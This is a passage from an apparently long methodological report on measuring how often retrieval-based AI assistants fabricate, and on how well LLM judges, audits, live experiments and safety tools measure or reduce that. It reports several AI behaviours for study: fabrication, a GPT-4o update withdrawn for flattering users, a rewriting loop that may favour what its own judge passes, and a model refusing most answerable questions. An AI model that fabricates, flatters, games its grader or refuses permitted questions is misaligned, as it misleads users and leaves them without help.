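*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) shows the effect of a similar overlap in real systems, though for search rankings instead of fabrications. Umbrela, a language-model judge of relevance, ranked the systems submitted to the 2024 TREC track on RAG very similarly to human judges. When the researchers used Umbrela both to re-rank those systems' search results and to score the new rankings, the scores were inflated, and Umbrela's ordering of the top systems no longer matched the human one.

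### Prompts about things that don't exist

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) comes closest to testing differential error on fabrications. Crayton asked six models about 180 invented cities, films and scientists, without retrieval, and varied the prompts. An automatic scorer labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented thing.

The scorer had an overall F1 score of 0.92 on a balanced sample of 288 responses, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 responses per prompt, chance could explain that spread. A comparison on 300 matched pairs of responses was more informative. A follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral follow-up by the scorer's labels, but only 2.3 points more by the reference labels, with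 an interval that included zero. The scorer therefore overstated the difference by 7 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. Two other contrasts had the same direction under both sets of labels.

The reference labels came from another language model, not people, so the 7 points measure disagreement between two automatic systems. The difference was also 2.3 points with a second reference model, which makes the scorer the more likely source of the error.

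### A confident answer in the wrong direction

Fiedler studied the same problem in comparisons of two language models. In his simulations, one model's true accuracy was 5 points higher. He set the judge's J at 0.3 for the weaker model and gradually raised it for the better one. Correction with a shared calibration set became steadily more biased, and by the time the two values of J were 0.3 apart, it was worse than using the raw verdicts. PPI++ with labels from each model stayed fairly accurate.

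He then used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. The table gives the results for one judge, Mistral Large.

| Accuracy of Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5, in points | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
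| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's calibration for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, with separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, with separate labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge's raw verdicts put it well behind Qwen, and applying a shared correction made the gap much larger. Both intervals excluded the true difference. The judge had passed 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. Calibrating the judge separately for each model avoided the confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to use. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated the difference.

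Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the two values differ. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, which was a clear warning against using a shared correction. The check gave no clear warning in maths, where the values were 0.40 and 0.52 and the interval for their difference included zero. Yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap there between two models that were almost equally accurate.

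The check is too weak on its own because J adds sensitivity and specificity. If a safety tool lowered the HR judge's sensitivity by 5 points and raised its specificity by 5 points, J would stay the same, but the judged rate would fall by 5 points with no change in fabrication. Evaluators should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately. In Fiedler's maths case, that would have given a warning for Mistral Large, which passed 95% of Qwen's correct reasoning and 89% of Gemma's, and the interval for that difference excluded zero.

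### Twenty upgrades of coding agents

Li's main study is closer to a before-and-after test, because it compares successive versions of an agent. It uses 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software problems and automated tests check whether each fix works. All 35 ran on the same simple framework. Before collecting any of the main verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of older and newer versions, then had language models judge the patches for 250 problems. A fourth judge stopped responding partway through, so the main results cover three judges and 60 comparisons.

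Li detected a differential component, meaning a δ that chance would not easily explain, in 32 of the 60 comparisons (53%). For a simulated judge whose errors depended on the problem but not on the version, the rate was about 1%. The raw judged difference was off from the test-based difference by 3.8 points on average. Transported calibration raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons less accurate.

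The increase was that large largely because the judges were weak. Their median J on these pairs was between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction multiplied every error by roughly three to five. In the fourth judge's partial results, the average error rose much less, from 3.5 to 5.2 points. But noise alone doesn't explain the increase, because transported calibration raised the error about fivefold in the real data and less than doubled it on average in the simulation without differential error.

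The judges also tended to accept more failed patches from the agents that solved more problems, even when Li compared failures on the same problem. Perhaps a better agent's failures look more like successes. If the same is true of fabrications, an improved agent's remaining fabrications would be harder to catch, and the judge's results would overstate the improvement.

In a smaller test on customer-service conversations, one judge rated the wrong agent higher. The benchmark's own check of the final database put GPT-4o 9 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on retail tasks, but GPT-6 Sol judged it 17.8 points ahead. Claude's agent often called a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbade but the database check did not test for. Li notes that the judge was arguably right about the policy, but it was measuring something other than the final state of the database.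 An HR judge that fails answers for tone or formatting could go wrong in the same way if the tool changes either.

Neither Fiedler nor Li studied fabrication. Li's paper is a preprint with a private repository, and its coding results depend on automated tests, which sometimes reject good patches and pass bad ones. Li has prepared a blind human review, but no reviewer has labeled anything yet. Most of the 20 pairs also involve a change of model, which may alter an agent's output more than a safety tool does. The 32 of 60 result therefore shows that differential error can be common, but the HR team can't use it to estimate the size of its own.

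### The paired audit

The remedy is to have people label both arms' responses to the same queries. For the invented HR team, the steps would be:

1. Choose a judge unrelated to any model in the tool, and freeze it.
2. Draw queries at random from the test set before looking at any verdicts, and take both arms' responses to each.
3. Have people label the responses blind to both the arm and the judge's verdicts.
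4. Subtract one arm's human-labelled rate from the other's, and calculate the interval from the paired differences. This is the main result.
5. Estimate the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J separately in each arm, with intervals, and publish the counts.
6. On the same queries, compare the judged difference with the human one. If they disagree by more than a margin set in advance, don't report the judged difference as evidence.

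The human-labelled difference is the main result because it doesn't depend on the judge. The estimates in step 5 can help explain a disagreement, but they are too imprecise to rule one out. If the team labelled 240 queries in both arms, it would find about 36 fabrications without the tool and 22 with it. If the judge's true sensitivity fell from 0.85 to 0.60, the margin on the estimated fall would be about ±24 points, so the team could barely detect even that large a change. For specificity the margin would be about ±6 points, so the team could miss a 5-point change, which is enough to hide the tool's whole effect.

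For the same reason, correcting each arm with its own calibration set is a poor substitute for labelling the pairs. Crayton tried this with 48 labelled responses per prompt and got a corrected difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

The judge's labels can still narrow the interval a little. If the judge has labelled all 400 pairs, the team can apply PPI++ to the difference for each query. Differential error doesn't bias the result, because the audited queries are a random sample, as long as the audit isn't too small. But Li found that with 80 labelled tasks, PPI++ narrowed the interval by only about 5%, from 14.9 points wide to 14.2, while ordinary PPI widened it to 19.8. Two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so there is little difference between them for the judge to predict, and its errors on both versions add up.

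### What the audit costs

At five minutes per response, the human labels would cost the invented team this much time:

| Queries labelled in both arms | Responses | Hours of labelling | Interval around the 6-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 13 | ±7.1 points |
| 240 | 480 | 40 | ±4.1 points |
| 400 | 800 | 67 | ±3.2 points |

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports that trusted reference labels cost about 16 times as much as judge scores, and the ratio is probably higher when HR staff spend five minutes on each label. If the judge's errors were equal in both arms, judge-only testing would need about four times as many queries as human labeling but would still cost less.

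The case for relying on the judge's comparison is strongest when the effect is large. Since δ is a weighted average of the changes in the judge's two error rates, it can't exceed the larger change. If earlier audits of similar tools suggest that neither rate moves by more than 5 points, a judged fall clearly above 5 points means fabrication really fell. Li's results give this some support. The tests showed a clear improvement in 27 of the 60 comparisons, and the judges detected it in 24 of those. The judges were less reliable when the tests were inconclusive, and reported an improvement in 8 of the other 33. A large judged difference can still be wrong if the judge applies a different rule, as the customer-service reversal shows.

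But when an agent rarely fabricates, no effect is large in this sense. If the true rate is 15% and the judge's errors stay the same, even a perfect tool would lower the judged rate by only 11.25 points. If the true rate is 5%, the drop would be 3.75 points, which a slight change in the judge's specificity could produce on its own.

Judge-only testing is therefore best for screening. If the team has ten versions of an instruction to decline, it can use the judge to help pick one or two to audit.

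A team with only 13 hours for labelling should consider spending them on gap questions. In the invented example, labelling both arms' responses takes 160 labels for either the 80 gap questions or 80 random queries. The gap questions would show a fall of 25 points in the fabrication rate, with an interval from 11 to 39, whereas the random queries would not show whether the rate rose or fell. The result would apply only to gap questions, so the team would still have to rely on the judge to detect any new fabrications that the tool introduces on answerable questions.

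## Measuring on live traffic

The hypothetical HR team's replay and audit both use a fixed list of queries. In real use, employees react to the assistant's answers, and the documents and topics keep changing, so the tool's effect may differ.

### What a replay misses

Follow-up questions depend on earlier answers, so when a team replays a saved conversation, the second question follows from the old agent's answer, even if the new version would have answered differently. Mistakes can also carry forward into later answers, though perhaps not often. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test of longer conversations, GPT-5 gave 299 incorrect references in its first answers to research questions and repeated 16 of them (5%) later.

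Testing with a language model in place of live users may miss some fabrications. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found significantly more hallucinations in conversations with people than with simulated users. People asked for more specific things, such as a particular weather forecast or a web address. Part of the difference may come from the labelling, because participants flagged hallucinations in their own conversations while outside annotators labelled the simulated ones.

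Rewording matters most for a tool that makes the agent decline more often. Suppose 1,000 employees in each arm ask the hypothetical HR assistant one question each, and 5% of the questions are gaps. Based on the replay, the team would expect 61 fabrications without the tool and 37 with it. The assistant would also decline about 48 questions without the tool and 120 with it. If half of the employees whose questions are declined reword them, and one in six of the reworded questions gets a fabricated answer, that adds 4 fabrications without the tool and 10 with it. The tool would then prevent 18 fabrications per 1,000 employees instead of 24.

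A replay on a frozen collection also can't show what happens when HR replaces a policy or announces a benefit that nobody had asked about before. New topics can change the rate a lot. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) labelled 400 real dialogues and found hallucinations in 163 of them (41%). The rate was 60% for maths problems and for questions about dates and times, compared with 42% for the next-highest topic. (The majority of the hallucinations were conflicts with facts, so these figures aren't fabrication rates.)

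Offline and live results can disagree without a known explanation. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments. OpenAI says in the release's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), that it is still investigating the discrepancy.

### Three designs

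In a silent parallel run, the live agent answers the user as usual, while a hidden copy with the tool receives the same query at the same moment. The team saves and labels both responses. This isolates the tool's effect on current queries and documents, and keeps the precision of a paired comparison. But users never see the hidden answers, so the team can't learn how they would react to them. Users' later questions also depend on the live agent's earlier answers, so only first questions give a clean comparison.

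According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company simulated the model's deployment on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing it, and looked for actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Astra received about 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about internal use, because external traffic differs.

A team can also randomly assign half its users to the agent with the tool and half to the agent without it over the same weeks. This isolates the tool's total effect, including any rewording and follow-up questions it causes.

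If the team can't randomise, perhaps because the software can only switch the tool on for a whole office, it can use a before-and-after series with a comparison group. Suppose the invented company's Dublin office gets the tool in June and its other offices don't. Dublin's fabrication rate falls from 6% to 3.5%, while the rate elsewhere falls from 6% to 5%. The estimated effect is the difference between these changes, a reduction of 1.5 percentage points. This assumes that, without the tool, Dublin's rate would have fallen by as much as the rate elsewhere. The team can partly check this by plotting weekly rates for several months before June and seeing whether the two groups moved together.

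| What changes during the test | Silent parallel run | Randomised users | Before-and-after series with a comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | Cancels out if both copies switch together | Cancels out if both arms switch together | Cancels out if both groups switch together |
| HR refreshes the document index | Can mimic an effect if it happens between the two runs of a query | Cancels out if both arms share the index | Can mimic an effect if the new documents matter more to one group |
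| Seasonal queries arrive | Cancels out | Cancels out | Can mimic an effect if the groups have different busy periods |
| Different people ask | Cancels out | Can mimic an effect if the tool drives some users away | Can mimic an effect if one office hires or loses staff |

A change that cancels out in the comparison can still alter the size of the tool's effect. For instance, a better model may leave the tool fewer fabrications to prevent.

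Model updates can distort a simple before-and-after comparison. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's free version, three weeks after introducing it. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version had higher factual error rates than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures. A team that switched on a safety tool in the same week as an update like this could easily blame the tool for the extra errors.

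### Why to randomise by user

Randomising each query separately would let one arm's behaviour affect the other's results. Suppose the version with the tool declines an employee's question about sabbaticals. She rewords it, and the new wording goes to the version without the tool, which fabricates. The fabrication counts against the version without the tool, even though the other version's decline prompted the question, so the comparison makes the tool look better than it is. If each employee stays in one arm throughout, the decline and the answer to the reworded question count towards the same arm.

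Colleagues may still pass answers to each other. If that happens often, the team can assign whole departments to an arm, though it will then have far fewer independent units.

The analysis should also treat the user as the unit, because one user's queries form a cluster, just as queries about one policy do. The team should report fabrications per user as well as per query. Otherwise, a tool that makes people ask the same question three times can lower the per-query rate by producing two extra declines.

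### Labelling a sample of live responses

The simplest approach is to draw responses at random from each arm and have people label them against the saved sources, without knowing which arm each response came from. But users in the two arms ask different questions, so the team loses the statistical benefit of comparing responses to the same query. To detect a fall from 6.1% to 3.7% with 80% power, the hypothetical team would need about 1,200 labelled responses per arm, or roughly 200 hours of work. A silent parallel run would need about 600 queries labelled in both arms, which takes half as long. Both sample sizes assume one query per employee.

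The team can get more from each label by oversampling the responses most likely to be fabrications. Suppose a judge flags 1,500 of the 10,000 responses that the assistant gives in a month without the tool, and people label 300 of the flagged responses and 300 of the others.

| Invented month of live responses | Total | Labelled | Fabrications found | Responses each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
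| Flagged | 1,500 | 300 | 105 (35%) | 5 |
| Not flagged | 8,500 | 300 | 3 (1%) | about 28 |

Of the 600 labelled responses, 108 (18%) are fabrications. This overstates the rate on live traffic because flagged responses make up half of the sample but only 15% of the traffic. Weighting the fabrication rates for flagged responses (35%) and unflagged responses (1%) by their shares of traffic gives 0.15 × 35% + 0.85 × 1%, or 6.1%. The margin of error is about 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 points for 600 responses drawn at random.

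Labelling unflagged responses is essential, because a team that labelled only flagged ones would miss an estimated 85 of the month's 610 fabrications. The unflagged group is also the least stable part of the estimate, because finding a fourth fabrication in its sample would raise the overall rate by nearly 0.3 points.

This method gives an unbiased rate even if the judge makes different errors in the two arms, because the judge's flags affect only how likely a person is to read a response, and the weights correct for that. A worse judge in one arm would widen the interval. The team has to record how many responses each group contains and how many were sampled in each arm, and hide the flags from the people who label.

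### Thumbs-down ratings and complaints

User ratings are a poor measure of fabrication because people complain only about errors they notice. An employee who believes an invented notice period may give the answer a thumbs-up. She may also give a thumbs-down when the assistant correctly declines to answer, because she wanted an answer. A safety tool that replaced fabrications with declines could therefore lower the ratings while making the assistant more reliable.

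User approval can be misleading. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. According to Infobae, the company said it had given too much weight to immediate reactions such as thumbs-up ratings.

Complaints are still useful for finding problems. A sudden cluster about parental leave may reveal a deleted policy days before a random sample would, and each confirmed complaint can become a test query for later versions. The team can also oversample responses that drew complaints, as long as it samples the responses without complaints too. OpenAI builds one of its factuality tests from conversations that users flagged, and warns that error rates on them should be much higher than in production.

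### A field test at a Korean financial service

Weighting is especially important when people inspect only some of the flagged responses. Cho and colleagues, whose Korean benchmark appeared in May 2026, also describe an internal field test of a deployed financial service. Human assessors evaluated 2,265 responses and flagged 960 as errors, a broad category that included outdated documents, badly handled prompt attacks and answers that needed trimming. Experts inspected 434 of the 960 and confirmed hallucinations in 224, or 51.6%.

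The researchers applied that share to all the flagged responses: 0.516 × 960 is about 495, which is 21.9% of 2,265. The estimate needs two assumptions:

- *The 1,305 unflagged responses contain no hallucinations.* If 5% of them did, the rate would be 24.8%.
- *The inspected cases are typical of the flagged ones.* If none of the other 526 contained a hallucination, the rate would be 9.9%, and if all of them did, it would be 33.1%.

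Those extremes are unlikely, but the paper doesn't explain how the 434 cases were chosen. If the experts picked the most suspicious ones first, 21.9% is too high. If they chose at random, the sampling error would be only about ±1.5 points, so the assumptions affect the estimate far more than the number of inspections does. Labelling even 200 random unflagged responses would have tested the first assumption.

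The definition also covers more than fabrication. The 224 cases include 11 needless refusals and 21 irrelevant answers, and leaving these out lowers the extrapolated rate to about 18.8%. In 82 of the remaining 192 cases, the agent added claims that the sources didn't support. In 65 it answered when the evidence was missing, and in 45 it contradicted the sources or the earlier conversation. Counting only contradictions would have missed about three-quarters of the 192 cases.

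Needless refusals made up 5% of the hallucinations in the field test, but 67% when the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer questions from the benchmark. The systems were different, so live use may not explain the gap, but a team that relied on the benchmark would have prepared for the wrong problem. The field test's queries included prompt attacks, so they may not have matched ordinary customers' questions either.

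### LinkedIn's support agent

A large, careful randomised test can still fail to measure fabrication. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers support questions from help articles. An automatic process repeatedly rewrites the agent's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. In the offline test, GPT-4.1 judged whether each response contained any factual claim that the retrieved articles didn't support, which is close to this section's measure of fabrication.

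| Version, offline | Hallucinated | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | 5.3% | 78.7% |
| Retrieval-only agent, ReAct style | 4.8% | 79.0% |
| Retrieval-only agent, OpenAI tools | 6.2% | 75.0% |
| Full support agent | under 0.1% | 87.8% |

The rise in complete answers is reassuring, because an agent that had merely declined more often would probably have given fewer of them. But the test used only 100 past interactions, and running each one several times doesn't add new questions. By the rule of three, finding no fabrications in 100 questions is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%. If the basic version's 5.3% came from about five interactions, the difference would fall just short of significance in an exact paired test even if the full agent fabricated nothing.

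GPT-4.1 judged the answers and also supplied scores that guided the rewriting of the instructions, so the process may have favoured answers that it passes. On a separate sample of 100 chats, the full automatic evaluation agreed with human labels 87% of the time. That figure covers relevance and completeness as well as support, but it still makes it hard to be confident in a rate below 0.1%. The offline test suggests a large improvement by GPT-4.1's labels, but it does not establish how rare fabrications became.

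The online test ran for two weeks on live support traffic. Wang and colleagues assigned half the users to the old agent and half to the new one, and each user kept the same agent throughout. The share of product questions resolved without a human rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, and the share of cancellations completed without a human rose from 61.9% to 66.6%. The accuracy of routing to the right human team rose from 38.2% to 68.8%, although according to the notes to the results, this was scored on a fixed set of 356 labelled cases.

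None of these outcomes measures hallucination. Self-service can even rise because of fabrication, since a customer who believes an invented answer has no reason to ask for a person. The researchers also monitored thumbs ratings and satisfaction, which didn't get worse, but a customer who believes an invented answer may rate it well too. The new agent combined rewritten instructions, a different way of searching and continuous automatic evaluation, so the test can't show which of them helped.

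The result for product questions may also compare different kinds of users. The published counts are 35,867 users for the old agent and 34,334 for the new one, and a random 50/50 split would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million tries. Most likely, the count includes only users with a product question, and the new agent changed who met that condition. Users of the new agent also averaged 1.33 conversations each, compared with 1.20 for the old one.

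This matters because the headline figure is a share of conversations. Based on the published counts, conversations not resolved by self-service fell by 14% as a share of all conversations, but by 4% relative to the number of users, from about 79 to 76 per 100. The new agent probably helped, but some of the 9-point gain may come from people returning more often.

LinkedIn could have measured fabrication with the same experiment. If the live rates were close to the offline ones, people would probably have needed to label only about 200 random conversations from each arm to detect the difference.

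### Error rates on ChatGPT traffic

Developers rarely publish error rates for real traffic. OpenAI did so with GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from that model's system card, gives these figures for models that could search the web:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
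| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

These rates measure whether claims are true, not whether the retrieved sources support them. The response-level rate counts only major errors. Of gpt-5-thinking's claims, 4.5% were incorrect, or about one for every three responses, so the share of responses with any error was probably well above the 4.8% with a major one.

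OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which announced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, has more recent percentages. According to AIGazine, a news site, 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses had a major error on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and 0.8% of its claims were incorrect. For GPT-5 Thinking, the figures in the same comparison were 7.3% and 1.1%. Since the earlier chart, GPT-5 Thinking's percentage of responses with a major error had risen by half, while its percentage of incorrect claims had fallen by three-quarters. The prompts or the scoring must have changed a great deal, so only comparisons within one card are safe.

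By August 2026, OpenAI was testing on prompts chosen to be difficult: factual questions from production, conversations that users had flagged, and medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access checked the answers for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets, but OpenAI says the results "do not reflect production prevalence". The factuality results for GPT-6 Astra in September came only from conversations that users had flagged.

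The October update made GPT-6 Luna less accurate than the version it replaced, though still more accurate than August's GPT-5.6 Luna. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that the GPT-6.2 version released in ChatGPT on 23 November markedly reduces hallucinations. Such reports give a company reason to retest its own agent, but they don't measure how often that agent fabricates when answering from the company's documents.

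### Monitoring after launch

Once the tool is live, the team should label a random sample of the same size every week, drawn by the same rule. If the team labels more whenever someone is worried, the record will mix changes in the agent's behavior with changes in where people looked. Extra investigations are fine as long as the team keeps them out of the weekly rate.

Suppose the invented team labels 100 live responses a week and the true rate is 3.7%. It will usually find between 0 and 8 fabrications. An alarm set at 8 or more would go off by chance in 3% of weeks, but the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is about 82%. Raising the limit to 11 cuts the yearly chance to about 6%. But if the rate went back up to 6.1%, the alarm would go off in about 4% of weeks, so the problem could go unnoticed for months.

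A running total catches a small, lasting rise sooner. Each week the team adds that week's fabrication count minus 5, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. The total tends to fall back towards zero at a fabrication rate of 3.7% and to climb at 6.1%. To set the alarm limit, the team can simulate many years at 3.7% and choose a limit that gives an acceptable number of false alarms, such as one every two years. A second alarm, triggered by a single very bad week, would catch sudden failures.

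For a randomised test with a planned end, an alpha-spending rule keeps repeated looks at the data valid by dividing the 5% risk of a false positive among them. With four equally spaced looks, the team could test each at about the 1.8% level. Wang and colleagues used such a correction when they stopped after two of four planned weeks. Stopping early still tends to overstate the benefit, and it leaves less time to see whether users' behaviour changes.

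The weekly record should include the versions of the model, instructions, tool and index that produced each response. LinkedIn typically runs its system's optimisation process every week, so a monthly rate for an agent like that could combine results from several versions. After any substantial change, the team should start a new series and have people label a fresh sample, including unflagged responses, because the judge may make different errors on the new version's answers. Keeping a small random group of users on the agent without the tool would also show whether the tool still helps, if the company can accept the extra fabrications those users will see.

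When the judge changes, the team should recalibrate it and rejudge the responses saved from recent weeks. Human labellers can also become stricter or more lenient after the tool goes live. To check for this, the team could slip 10 old responses with settled labels into each week's batch and leave them out of the rate.

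## What safety tools did when they were measured

A safety tool can act before or after the agent writes its answer. An instruction to decline is part of the agent's prompt. A sufficiency check stops the agent from answering if the retrieved text isn't enough to answer the question. A blocking check replaces the finished answer with a decline if a claim lacks support. A repair step edits the finished answer instead, by deleting unsupported claims, replacing them with text from the sources or rewriting them.

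These tools should change different counts in the outcome table, and each can do its own kind of damage:

| Tool | What should change | Harm to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to decline | Fabrications on gap questions become right declines | Supported answers become needless declines |
| Sufficiency check | Fabrications on gap questions and after failed searches become right declines | Needless declines when the check overlooks the passage that settles the question |
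| Blocking check | Fabrications on any question become declines | Supported answers become needless declines |
| Repair step | Fabrications on answerable questions become supported answers | Lost content, new errors and answers that miss the question |

When a question is answerable, a repair step can give the employee the answer that a blocking check would withhold, but on a gap question it has nothing to replace the invented claim with. Suppose the hypothetical HR assistant replies, "The company pays for eye tests every two years. Its health insurance covers all permanent staff." Deleting the unsupported first sentence leaves a true statement about insurance, which the team would score as a supported answer even though a decline would have been more helpful. A team testing a repair step should count such replies separately.

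### Instructions to decline

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used 50 items to test an instruction to decline. Some items were answerable, and others had missing or conflicting evidence. With the instruction alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered an item they should have declined, so a more elaborate tool could not improve on that result. For the older GPT-3.5-turbo, adding another abstention mechanism to the instruction cut the rate of such answers from 6% to 4%, a difference of one item.

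GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also declined 10% of the answerable items. The combined tool's accuracy of 96–98% implies that this was only one or two items per model, so the 10% is a very uncertain estimate of how often the instruction causes needless declines. The zero is also uncertain, because even a result of zero on 50 items that all called for a decline would be compatible with a true rate of 6%. In the same paper's stress test, GPT-4o declined all 100 questions, which came without evidence. None of them was answerable, so the test can't measure needless declines.

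Larger tests suggest that fewer hallucinations can come with many wrong refusals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a result from the HalluLens benchmark, in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it answered but wrongly refused 57% of the answerable questions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues also found that better refusal doesn't necessarily raise overall accuracy.

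But a model can decline more often without giving fewer correct answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models without retrieval, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of its questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. The whole difference came from how often they declined to answer, which was about 31% of the time for Llama and less than 3% for Gemma.

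A team could use a method from *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) to find out how many supported answers its assistant misses by declining. The researchers first ask each question with a prompt that encourages refusal to some degree, then repeat the refused questions with a prompt that forces an answer. If most of the HR assistant's forced answers were supported, the instruction to decline would be too strong.

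### Checks on the retrieved text

A sufficiency check has to be fast because it runs on every query. In *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers for this kind of task. The classifiers were comparable in accuracy to Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o and ran orders of magnitude faster. *GaRAGe*, by Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, provides data for testing such a check. It has 2,366 questions with more than 35,000 annotated passages, and includes questions that a system should decline to answer.

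High accuracy at this task doesn't translate directly into a lower fabrication rate. A perfect check would keep the invented HR assistant from answering any of the 80 gap questions, but the assistant already declined 30 of them, so the check would remove only 50 fabrications on those questions.

The effect also depends on what the system does after the check finds too little evidence. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a set of checks for small language models. If the search returns nothing with a high enough confidence score, the system withholds the passages and lets the model answer from memory. It also skips the later comparison with the sources, since there are none. On a gap question, this design could cause the fabrication that a sufficiency check should prevent.

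### SAFESHIELD's check of the finished answer

SAFESHIELD also checks finished answers and blocks the ones that fail. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary tested it on 400 questions from SQuAD, a public set of questions about short passages. Each question came with ten passages, one of which contained the answer. They compared it with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, running both on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the same search settings.

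With SAFESHIELD, 89.5% of responses counted as faithful to the retrieved text and 10.5% did not, compared with 82.0% and 18.0% for NeMo Guardrails. If we treat the two sets of responses as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 3 to 12 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 7.5-point difference is harder to interpret, partly because the paper doesn't name the judge of faithfulness. The paper also has no arm with retrieval but no safety tool, so the difference measures SAFESHIELD's advantage over a rival product rather than the effect of adding SAFESHIELD. The search found the right passage for every question, so the test contained no gap questions. The paper doesn't report declines for this test either, but SAFESHIELD probably didn't block many good answers, because its answers exactly matched the reference answer 69.0% of the time, compared with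 65.5% for NeMo Guardrails.

A second experiment is more informative because it changed only one thing. The researchers ran the system on 200 questions with retrieved passages, first normally and then with the passages hidden from the final check.

| SAFESHIELD, 200 questions | Check sees the passages | Check does not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Responses blocked | 5.5% | 34.0% |
| Correct decisions to release or block | 96.0% | 69.5% |
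| Released responses that were faithful | 95.8% | 95.5% |

Without the passages, the check blocked about 57 more responses, but the responses it released were no more faithful. Adding the passages changed the decision from wrong to right on 55 questions and from right to wrong on 2, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

If the faithfulness figures apply to every released response, about 8 of the 200 questions received an unfaithful response when the check saw the passages, and about 6 when it didn't. A team that measured only fabrications as a share of all queries would conclude that hiding the passages from the check had helped slightly, even though that version was worse.

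### Commercial groundedness checks

Several cloud providers sell checks that compare an answer with its sources. Microsoft's can also correct the answer. In an example from its documentation, the correction feature changes "SuperWidget v2.1" to v2.2 to match the source. Microsoft's check supports only English.

Much of the public testing comes from companies that sell related products or services. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tested seven detectors, including the company's own product and others from Azure, Google, AWS and Vectara, on the company's own pharmaceutical benchmark. Caylent, a consultancy, compared Amazon's check with a score from Claude for a client's legal chatbot.

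Shelf's *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations* reports that Microsoft's check caught 35% of the answers that Shelf had deliberately mismatched, and that 73% of its flags were right. The post is undated, and Microsoft may have improved the service since. Mismatched answers may also be easier or harder to detect than an agent's own fabrications.

These tests measure detection, so a team has to work out what blocking the flagged answers would do. At Shelf's detection rate, the check would stop about 21 of the hypothetical HR assistant's 60 fabrications. How many good answers it would block depends on its false-alarm rate. If half of Shelf's examples were good answers, that rate was about 13%, and the check would block about 40 of the assistant's 300 supported answers. The tool would then be worth using only if a fabrication did at least about twice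 as much harm as a supported answer does good.

### Deleting, replacing and rewriting claims

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a study from Leiden in August 2026, compared three kinds of repair on the same answers. It used the test portion of RAGTruth, in which people had marked the unsupported passages. A trained detector flagged 916 answers. The researchers split these into 7,926 claims and used the language model Qwen-2.5-32B to estimate how likely the source was to support each one. They sent the 3,014 claims that scored below 0.50 for repair.

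Each answer then existed in four versions: one was untouched, one had its doubtful claims deleted, one had them replaced with source text, and one had them rewritten. When the repair step couldn't replace or rewrite a claim, it deleted the claim instead. In the replacement version, it deleted 2,248 of the 3,014 claims. Deletion was also the most common repair in the rewriting version, with 1,642 claims deleted, 913 rewritten and 459 replaced.

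Three models judged whether each version contained unsupported content. The published counts and differences give these rates:

| Answers judged to contain unsupported content | Untouched | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
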